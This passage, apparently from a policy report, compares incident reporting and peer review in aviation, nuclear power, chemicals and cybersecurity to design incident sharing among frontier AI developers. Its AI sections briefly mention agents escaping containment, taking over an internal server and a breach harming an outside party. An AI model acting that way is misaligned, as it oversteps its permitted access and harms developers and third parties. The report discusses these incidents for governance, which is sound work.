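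The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. An early FAA form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But reporting meant confessing to the agency that could suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It turned to NASA, which knew about flying and had no power to punish anyone. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

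### From the cockpit to the public database

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a typical report. A private pilot flying up the Californian coast called air traffic control four times without an answer, then descended to pass beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey. The pilot turned to stay close to land, flew half a mile into that airspace, noticed after about a minute and turned back. In the report, the pilot blames loss of awareness and choice of route, but also mentions years of poor radio reception and suggests a ridge where the FAA could put a relay.

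NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how such a report is handled:

1. The pilot fills in a form, nearly always online. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They forward any account of a crime or an accident to the authorities with the name still attached, so NASA asks people not to send these.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it.
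4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may telephone the pilot with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of reporting, removes all identifying details and destroys the original.
6. The finished record goes into a database that anyone can search.

Once NASA has returned the strip to the pilot, it can't reveal the pilot's name because it no longer has it. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Without names, NASA also can't track who reports and who doesn't. This hardly matters when hundreds of thousands of people could report, but it would matter in an exchange with six members.

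Analysts also decide which details to keep. In the same newsletter, they replaced some airport names with "ZZZ" but kept Monterey because the location was part of the lesson. Not every report gets this much attention. The system's director said in an old InvestigateWest article that staff fully processed only about 20 per cent of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

### What the FAA promises

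One of the two protections in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) covers the report itself. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report, or use it or anything derived from it in enforcement, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Federal regulations contain the same restriction on use.

The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It may still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

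- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The final condition was stricter until the FAA changed the rule in 2011. AOPA explains that pilots sometimes first heard of a problem when an FAA inspector called weeks after the flight, when the 10 days had already passed. The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers covered by their own separate programme. The FAA's document also offers no protection against private lawsuits.

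The arrangement gives pilots a selfish reason to be frank. The Monterey pilot's aircraft was broadcasting its position, so the FAA could have noticed the violation by itself. Reporting to NASA does not make the FAA more likely to notice a violation, and it removes the penalty if the FAA does. An AI developer that reports to a regulator, by contrast, gives the regulator information it might never have found otherwise.

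### How many people report

The system received about 400 reports a month when it began. The table shows how much reporting has grown since then, using NASA's counts up to 2023 and an estimate from NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing to the White House budget office.

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025 | 126,000 (upper-range estimate) |

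The 2023 figure appears to be the latest full-year count NASA has published. The total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million reports by April 2026. NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, about half from airline and air-taxi pilots. The 39 per cent fall in 2020 coincided with the collapse in air travel during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about safety or candour.

Airlines now forward most of these reports to NASA from their internal reporting programmes. They were expected to forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports in 2025, or 85 per cent, with only about 18,900 coming directly from individuals. According to Air Facts Journal, more than 500 aviation organisations have agreements with the FAA to run such programmes. Forwarding saves staff from filling in two forms, but the employer has usually seen the report first.

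NASA's sister system for railways shows how employers' control over access can limit reporting. It works on the same principles and also costs about $3 million a year to run, roughly what the Frontier Model Forum received in revenue in 2025. But NASA expected it to bring in no more than 4,000 reports, at about $750 each, compared with $24 in aviation. Pilots need nobody's permission to report, whereas railway staff get their protection through agreements that their employers sign with the regulator, and few railway companies have joined. Other differences between the two industries must account for part of the gap in cost per report.

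### Airlines that pool their data

The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007. Its members are organisations, which contribute digital flight data as well as their employees' safety reports. The flight data is useful partly because it doesn't depend on candour, since a recorder captures a badly flown approach whether or not the crew mention it.

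| Year | Members |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 airlines |
| 2012 | 42 organisations of all kinds |
| 2015 | 45 airlines and 15 business aircraft operators |
| 2019 | 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators, 12 universities, 5 manufacturers and 2 maintenance companies |
| 2025 | More than 275 organisations of all kinds |

The figures for 2007, 2012 and 2025 come from ASIAS, those for 2015 from the Flight Safety Foundation and those for 2019 from NBAA (2019), an association of business aircraft operators. MITRE, the nonprofit that analyses the data, counts four airlines at the start instead of seven, possibly because it counts those that agreed to share data while ASIAS counts those that signed up. MITRE also reports that 46 airlines now account for over 99 per cent of American airline operations. With hardly any airlines left to recruit, the programme has grown by admitting other kinds of operator.

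Airlines do not see each other's records. MITRE holds the data in de-identified form, and according to NBAA (2017), the FAA and the members receive only aggregated results, which they cannot attribute to any one operator. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their performance with an industry norm. Joining is free, but members must share data, which limits free riding more than the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement does.

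ASRS can therefore be described as a network of many thousands of people who each deal only with NASA, and ASIAS as a network of several dozen airlines, and now many smaller operators, that each deal with MITRE. ASRS reached its size because people can report to it without becoming members. ASIAS began with a few airlines and took five years to reach 42 members, whereas the alliance behind SAFE passed 120 members in about a week.

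### What changed as a result

NASA credits ASRS with helping to shape several practices, including crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential activity at critical stages of flight. These claims come from NASA's own anniversary newsletter, and it is hard to know how much the reports contributed.

Smaller changes are easier to trace. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led an FAA office to discover that two charts showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and the office arranged a correction. NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, of which it had sent 7,436 by the end of 2023, one for every 278 reports.

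ASIAS reports more than 150 completed studies, which led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry team, to adopt 24 safety measures. According to ASIAS's own history, the team adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data in 2014, without waiting for an accident or incident. At Denver, analysis of the collision risk between arriving aircraft led to a new approach path for one runway in 2022, although the whole effort took a decade. The team also reported an 83 per cent fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents by late 2007, but ASIAS had only just begun by then, so it can't account for that fall.

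### Reports that did not prevent an accident

NASA does not verify the reports, and people decide for themselves whether to submit one. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a stronger reason to report than one who noticed a badly lit taxiway, so the database probably overrepresents violations relative to other hazards. The reports also cannot be used to reliably estimate how often events occur, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

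A shared programme for charter operators has the same difficulty. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counts 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The organisers suggest that safer flying or the season could explain the fall, but acknowledge that members may have been reporting less.

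Even plentiful information may not prevent an accident. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. Homendy (2026) reports in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that, for two helicopter routes, helicopters and aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times.

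Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, but the FAA did neither. The FAA had this warning, unlike the one in 1974, which never left a single airline.

There were also failures of participation and candour. The army took little part in safety reporting systems. CBS News found that flights on missions similar to the helicopter's had come within 1,000 feet of other aircraft 687 times in 52 months, and the NTSB concluded that army safety staff had not recognised such encounters. Inside the FAA's air traffic organisation, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made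 a facility look bad. Safe harbour from the regulator does little to protect staff from that pressure.

The problem persists. In August 2026 NASA's newsletter printed a controller's account of a light aircraft crossing the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller wrote that colleagues had "been screaming about this for years" and begged somebody to fix the approach.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

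Aviation has many more possible reporters than frontier AI development. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so NASA can describe an event fully without exposing the pilot. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the limits on anonymity calculated earlier apply however carefully a custodian edits their reports. Collecting reports from engineers would increase the number of possible reporters, since the developers employ thousands of people. But perhaps a dozen of them will know about a particular runaway test, and their managers will know who they are.

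Publishing averages, as ASIAS does, avoids describing individual events but also works badly in a small group. If *n* companies have an average incident rate of *A*, a member whose own rate is *x* can work out the average for the others:

average of the others = (*nA* − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

In a network of two, a member that sees the average rate can use its own rate to work out the other's exactly. In a network of six, a company with a rate of 2 that sees an average of 12 can work out that the other five average 14, and it may well be able to guess which of them is responsible for the high average. With 46 airlines, one company's rate hardly affects the average.

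SAFE would collect reports from companies, so it resembles ASIAS more than the NASA system its organisers cite. The difference affects what a safe harbour has to cover. Pilots fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear because it issues them. AI researchers, who have no licence, are more likely to fear dismissal for revealing confidential information, particularly since the firings at OpenAI, and waiving a government penalty would not protect them from that. Employers could promise not to punish staff who report, as participating railways do. They could also forward cases from their internal systems, as airlines do. That would take little work, but each company would control which cases it shared.

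A neutral custodian is easier to copy. NASA's analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline while they do the job. NIST is perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI, since it has technical staff and does not fine developers. It would need enforcement agencies to promise not to ask for the reports, as the FAA promised NASA. It would also need analysts who understand frontier models and no longer own shares in the companies that make them. Unlike most reports of pilots' mistakes, a report containing a working jailbreak is useful to attackers, so NIST could not put everything in a public database.

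The immunity rule itself transfers less well, as its four conditions show when applied to an AI developer.

| The FAA's condition | Applied to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Plausible if nobody told the agent to do it, but doubtful if staff saw a warning and let the run continue |
| No crime, accident or lack of competence | A contained escape could qualify. The breach of Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider, would probably count as an accident |
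| No finding of violation in five years | Reasonable for one pilot, but a company that runs billions of agent tasks could lose its protection after a single finding |
| A report within 10 days | OpenAI found on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal server, so its report would have been due on 15 July, two days after the Hugging Face breach ended |

The third condition would need the most rewriting. A regulator could apply it to repeated failures of the same kind, so that a company lost its protection only for problems it had already been told to fix. The 10-day limit is too long for warning other developers, though it may be adequate for deciding who deserves leniency.

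A waiver also requires a regulator that can impose penalties. No American federal agency licenses AI developers. California could waive its fines under SB 53, but its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws. The European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, so it could adopt something like the FAA's rule more directly. Even then, a company that did not expect to be caught would have little reason to seek the waiver. Aircraft broadcast their positions, whereas outsiders in 2026 often could not tell whose agent had attacked them. Making agents easier to trace, as GovAI proposes, would therefore give developers more reason to report.

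## Nuclear power and chemicals: peer review with and without sanctions

NASA's system for pilots relies on voluntary reports. American nuclear power companies report events to one another, and since the early 1980s they have also sent experts to inspect one another's plants. Their chief executives meet in private to hear the plants' grades. The American chemical industry started its own safety programme in 1989 but let each company assess itself.

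### How the utilities came to inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and whose board is almost entirely made up of their own executives. According to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, its first head was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record.

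Every company licensed to build or run an American nuclear power plant has belonged to INPO from the start. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counts 27 members. By January 2025 there were 22, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO wrote part of that report. Every licence holder still belongs, so the number fell because fewer companies own plants, not because members resigned.

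INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. It employs about 305 permanent staff. Utilities also lend it employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025, or about 30 for each American member, although some come from abroad. Many pairs of members have direct ties through engineers who have worked in each other's plants.

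### A plant evaluation, step by step

The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. One third were permanent inspectors, another third were on long loans, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only. An evaluation took five or six weeks:

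1. The team spends two weeks analysing data that the plant has sent.
2. It spends two weeks at the plant.
3. It spends a week writing the report and reviewing it internally.
4. It may spend another week going through the findings with INPO's president.

At the plant, the visitors examine operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, training and radiation protection. They also look at how well departments work together and whether staff find and correct their own mistakes. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, real start-ups and shutdowns. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and often sets them higher than the law requires.

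An evaluation depends less on candour than a confidential report does, because an operator cannot hide a mistake made in front of a visitor the way a pilot can leave an embarrassing detail off a form. INPO still considers frank conversations with staff essential, and says they depend on everyone keeping the results private.

INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The grade reflects the team's findings and the judgement of its managers and INPO's senior staff. The utility's chief executive hears it at a closing meeting. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

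When the Oil Spill Commission reported, about 40 per cent of sites had a rating of 1, and 10 to 15 per cent, or roughly seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

A poorly rated plant gets more visits, a plan for improvement and experts on loan from other companies. If the plant's owner does not respond, INPO's head can go to the owner's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend the owner's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member.

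INPO now alternates full peer reviews by 18 to 25 people with shorter visits by a team that starts at about four and grows if the plant is doing badly. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor performance data from every plant. This arrangement saves effort, but fewer outsiders now see the plants whose data look good.

### Reporting events to the other plants

Members must also report events to INPO. The most urgent reports are due within six business days of discovery, two more than SAFE's draft allows, and complete reports are due within 90 days. INPO's analysts look for lessons that apply elsewhere, sort them into four levels of importance and send them out. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and evaluators check at each plant whether they have.

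SAFE would ask about repairs only at the company that had the incident, whereas INPO checks whether every other member has fixed the same weakness. A check like INPO's could have shown whether all of Irregular's customers had corrected the faulty test environment.

### Why the criticism counts

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the transformation of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island to what he calls communitarian regulation, in which the companies regulated themselves as a community. Each depended on the others' conduct, because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against them all. The industry had been fragmented before the accident, when a utility was, in Rees's words as quoted by the Oil Spill Commission, an "island unto itself". The utilities then united against what Rees calls a "mutual internal threat", the unsafe companies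 among them.

Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that "we sink or swim together". Chief executives had to attend the meeting on evaluations, where their peers asked those with poor grades what they had done and how they would improve. A chief executive can ignore a critical report more easily than he or she can ignore 25 colleagues who fear paying for the consequences.

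The Price-Anderson Act makes every nuclear licence holder help pay after a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance. A separate mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL reads INPO's evaluations and charges less for well-rated sites. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No company had tried this when the Oil Spill Commission reported.

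Besides the insurers, plants answer to the NRC, which can refuse to renew a plant's licence or revoke it. According to StoneTurn's report on safety at work in the nuclear industry, the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and in 2009 most plants received the equivalent of at least three full-time inspectors. INPO does not normally pass on its evaluations, but if it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner has not told the NRC, it makes sure the NRC finds out. Members therefore get confidentiality but not the leniency that the FAA offers pilots.

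The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was an early test of these pressures. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

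The Oil Spill Commission presents Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority. The case also shows how weak private criticism can be by itself, since INPO complained for years but the decisive step was a government order. On other occasions, pressure from INPO was enough. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's head told the commission that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they resolved safety problems.

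### What the performance data can and cannot show

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. The table uses its own figures from 2007.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | – | One seventh of the 1980s level |
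| Rate of industrial accidents | – | One seventh of the 1980s level |

The improvement in output has lasted. Neill (2026), in *Nuclear Energy*, gives a figure of 92.7 per cent for 2025. The NRC reported in 2026 that no reactor was in the three worst of its five performance categories.

Nobody can tell from these figures how much INPO contributed. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC, the insurers and the industry's research institute were also working on safety over the same period, and operators were gaining experience. The number of reactors has also fallen from 104 to 94 since about 2010, which would raise the average if the weaker ones closed first. Jeff Place, a senior INPO executive, gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). In 1998 researchers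 at MIT modelled INPO's effect and concluded that it had reduced unexpected shutdowns, but any such model depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO.

INPO's grades don't show how much plants improved, because INPO raised its standards as plants got better. The share of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed about the same up to 2007. The figures in the table mostly measure reliability. Major accidents are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence of how likely the next one is.

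INPO has also missed problems, or at least failed to prevent them. In 2002 it warned members about damage to the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it attributed partly to a poor safety culture. Three years later it added principles of safety culture to its evaluation criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

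### New reactor companies hesitate to join

Dozens of companies, many of them start-ups, now want to build new types of reactor in the United States. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, asked nine of them, all in a government pilot scheme, whether they would join INPO's programmes. One, Natura Resources, already belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is separate from the full membership that plant operators hold.

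| Position in April 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Already in the supplier programme | Natura Resources |
| Hoped to join, perhaps that year | Oklo |
| Possible, but made no commitment | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
| Replied without answering the question | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

Aalo said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, and that applying INPO's model to them raised questions. It would keep using INPO's best practices in the meantime. Aalo had some reason to wait, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. But a company that borrows the practices without joining gets part of the benefit without opening itself to inspection. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thought newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape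 because they had not experienced how it improves efficiency.

The costs fit this explanation, because only companies with working reactors can save money by avoiding shutdowns. Place said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If the country's 54 sites shared INPO's whole budget equally, each would pay about $2 million a year, so avoiding one shutdown would cover a site's share for almost five years.

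Place replied that the whole industry is at risk if its members do not come together. He said that INPO had 11 reactor suppliers in its programme, had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. It was also inviting newcomers onto a committee where they could influence how it works. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* covers one of the 11 suppliers. Many of the others are years from producing power, and insurers may press them to join when they do.

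The hesitation matters more because the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This argument is reasonable for plants that INPO inspects, but it does not apply to a new operator that does not join INPO.

### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

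The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose environmental rules on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

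Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. All of the association's members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, had to sign up to ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much.

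| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 to 27 in recent decades | About 180 |
| Who assessed a member | Visitors, including staff of other members | The member itself |
| What the standards covered | Practices and results | Practices |
| What followed poor performance | Questions from peers, higher insurance costs, possible suspension | An offer of help; expulsion was possible, but the association had not used it |

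A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement.

### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with the rest of the industry. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants.

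American factories have to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used 246 of those chemicals and gave greater weight to the more dangerous ones. For each chemical, they divided the pounds released by the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. That amount is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then calculated

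relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected of a plant of that size in that branch of the industry.

Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known, concentrated on chemicals, or more polluting than similar companies. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant amount.

Comparing the periods before and after the programme began gives a similar result. After King and Lenox allowed for other differences, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the programme's members did not lead the reduction, possibly because activists and regulators turned their attention to companies outside it.

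When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. That test could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions, but weaker reason to think that it made them worse. It does not measure accidents or injuries to workers.

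The Oil Spill Commission viewed the programme more favourably, crediting the informal pressure that executives of leading companies put on companies that fell behind. INPO also relies on such pressure, but its executives learn which companies have fallen behind from inspections that others carry out.

### How a voluntary programme can attract poor performers

Adverse selection, in economics, occurs when the people or companies that gain most from an arrangement are its least desirable participants. A polluting company has more to gain than a clean one from a badge that makes the two look alike. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also discusses moral hazard, which here means joining and then making less effort because the badge gives protection.

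The following figures are invented. Public pressure costs a polluting company $6 million a year and a clean one $1 million. Membership costs $0.75 million. Without outside checks, the public only half believes the membership badge, so joining halves the pressure. With certification, the public fully believes the badge and the pressure disappears, but the polluter must spend $4 million a year to meet the standard.

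| | Polluting company | Clean company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from joining without certification | $2.25 million | −$0.25 million |
| Yearly gain from joining with certification | $1.25 million | $0.25 million |

Without certification, only the polluter joins, and it doesn't clean up, because doing so would turn its gain from joining into a loss. With certification, both companies join and the polluter cleans up. But if the audit cost each company more than $0.25 million a year, the clean one would stay out again.

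The evidence for adverse selection in Responsible Care is mixed. Most participants already belonged to the trade association when it made the programme compulsory, so they may have joined the association for its lobbying. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 polluted more than similar outsiders, as adverse selection would predict. But so did companies that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting dirtier over time.

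By October 2002, the industry had replaced its original codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme to improve. Both accounts are evidence that the rules became stricter, but neither compares emissions before and after the changes, so they do not show whether plants polluted less.

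Several factors besides sanctions could each explain part of the difference between the two programmes' results. Responsible Care had many more members, in a more varied industry, and it lacked INPO's inspectors as well as its sanctions. King and Lenox note, citing Rees, that nuclear power had fewer companies, less competition and a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Which nuclear conditions AI developers share

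*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum can help govern frontier AI. The comparison with INPO is encouraging in some respects, but AI developers lack several of the conditions that supported INPO.

| Condition in nuclear power | Do AI developers share it? |
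|---|---|
| One company's accident harms the others | Largely, through politics and public opinion |
| There are few companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly | Yes, within the Forum |
| Companies seldom compete for customers | No |
| Plants use a few designs that change slowly | No |
| A regulator can close a plant | Only in part; the United States has no licensing of AI models |
| Insurers expect membership and read the evaluations | No |

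Competition is the most important difference between utilities and AI developers. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a utility could explain its mistakes to another without helping it win customers. Utilities in some regions now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information, which suggests that competition need not end an established exchange. But electricity is the same whoever produces it, whereas a better way to train a safe model may also make the model more attractive to customers. INPO's members also withhold data on power markets, and AI developers would find it harder to separate safety information from commercial information.

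The oil industry faced a similar problem when the Oil Spill Commission suggested that it copy INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that antitrust concerns weigh more heavily on oil companies than on regulated utilities, and that operators would worry about exposing proprietary information. AI developers have the same worries and could hardly lend their engineers to a rival for 18 months. Hiring permanent inspectors, as INPO also does, would be easier than borrowing them, but INPO matches industry salaries to attract them, which would be expensive in AI.

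Visits every two years would also be too infrequent, because a developer may replace its best model several times in between. Evaluators could instead examine things that change more slowly, such as how a company isolates its tests, who can stop a run and what staff do after an alarm. These were the weak points in the Hugging Face breach. Continuous monitoring like INPO's could cover the time between visits, if developers agreed to supply the data.

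Insurance would be difficult to reproduce for AI. Reddy argues that insurers could set premiums for nuclear plants because they had data from past incidents and plant designs were fairly stable, while AI systems change quickly and there is no record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It is also harder to prove that a model caused a particular harm. AI developers do not have to pay for one another's accidents, so they lack the direct financial reason to inspect competitors' work that utilities have.

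Adverse selection is already a risk. Outsiders cannot see what each signatory of the Forum's agreement contributes, so a careless developer would gain more from signing than a careful one. The Forum screens applicants for their commitment to safety, which is more than the chemical association appears to have done, but a company can become careless after it joins.

NEIL's rule that a company must belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight might be the easiest part of the nuclear system to adopt. A government or a large customer could set a similar condition for any developer whose models it buys. A small company could then choose another evaluator instead of joining a body run by its largest competitors, and membership would help a developer qualify for contracts that it could otherwise lose. The buyer would still need someone independent to judge whether the alternative was equivalent.

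## Cybersecurity sharing centres: what happens as membership grows

*Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) reports that the centre through which American financial companies warn one another about cyberattacks had more than 7,000 members by June 2010, whereas INPO has 22 American members. Researchers have also come closer to measuring how size affects sharing in cybersecurity than in any other field, using a survey of one centre's members and records from another centre's platform.

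### How a sharing centre works

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, helps organisations in one sector, such as banking, water or health care, share information about cyber threats. For example, a bank could warn other members that criminals had sent its staff a fake invoice containing malicious software. The US government began promoting these centres in 1998, and the financial sector's centre opened in 1999.

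1. The bank sends the centre the file, the address of the server it contacts and a short account of what happened.
2. The centre's analysts check the report and look for others that describe the same attack.
3. Somebody marks who may see the result. The financial centre has used four colours: white, green, yellow and red. In schemes like this, white usually means that anyone may see an item, and red that only named people may.
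4. The centre passes the information on to that audience as a warning, a pattern for security software to look for, or advice on repairs.
5. Other members search their own systems for the same attack and may reply with what they find.

The centre is therefore a custodian of members' reports. Most of these reports concern outside attackers rather than members' own failures, so the evidence from these centres probably makes sharing look easier than it would be for AI incidents.

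### A few members supply most of the reports

The best figures on who contributes come from Luxembourg, where the national computer emergency team runs a threat-sharing platform on the open-source program MISP. Members post descriptions of threats, called events. Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2023) analysed the platform's records up to February 2022 in *Efficient collective action for tackling time-critical cybersecurity threats*. The averages in the table are calculated from their counts.

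| Members | Organisations | Events posted | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest contributors | 10 | 26,406 | 2,641 |
| Other contributors | 475 | 13,233 | 28 |
| Posted nothing to the whole community | 1,423 | 0 | 0 |
| All members | 1,908 | 39,639 | 21 |

Three quarters of the members shared nothing with the whole community, and ten organisations supplied two thirds of the events. Some of these members may have shared privately in smaller groups, which the researchers could not observe. Some contributors also seem to have uploaded years of old material when they joined, so a high count may not mean that an organisation posts regularly.

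The platform could lose all 1,423 silent members without losing a single event from its common pool. If it lost only its two largest contributors, it would lose a third of them. The number of members therefore says little about how much a centre receives, or how secure its supply is. Three quantities determine the total:

total reports = members × share of members that contribute × reports per contributor.

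Suppose a centre grows from 1,000 members to 2,000, the share that contribute falls from 40 to 25 per cent, and each contributor still sends ten reports a year. The total rises from 4,000 reports to 5,000, but the average per member falls from 4 to 2.5. Growth has increased both the total number of reports and the amount of free riding. Gillard and colleagues cite a study of peer-to-peer networks which found that larger communities provided more in total, although their individual members were less inclined to cooperate.

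In their own main test, they measured the time between the first entry and the last change for 22,423 events that members had marked as complete. They compared this time with the number of organisations on the platform when the event began, allowing for the event's complexity, the experience of the organisation that posted it and several other factors. Completion time varied with membership raised to the power of −0.346, so a doubling of membership went with a 21 per cent shorter completion time. Experience had a stronger association. When an organisation had completed twice as many events before, its next one took about 35 per cent less time.

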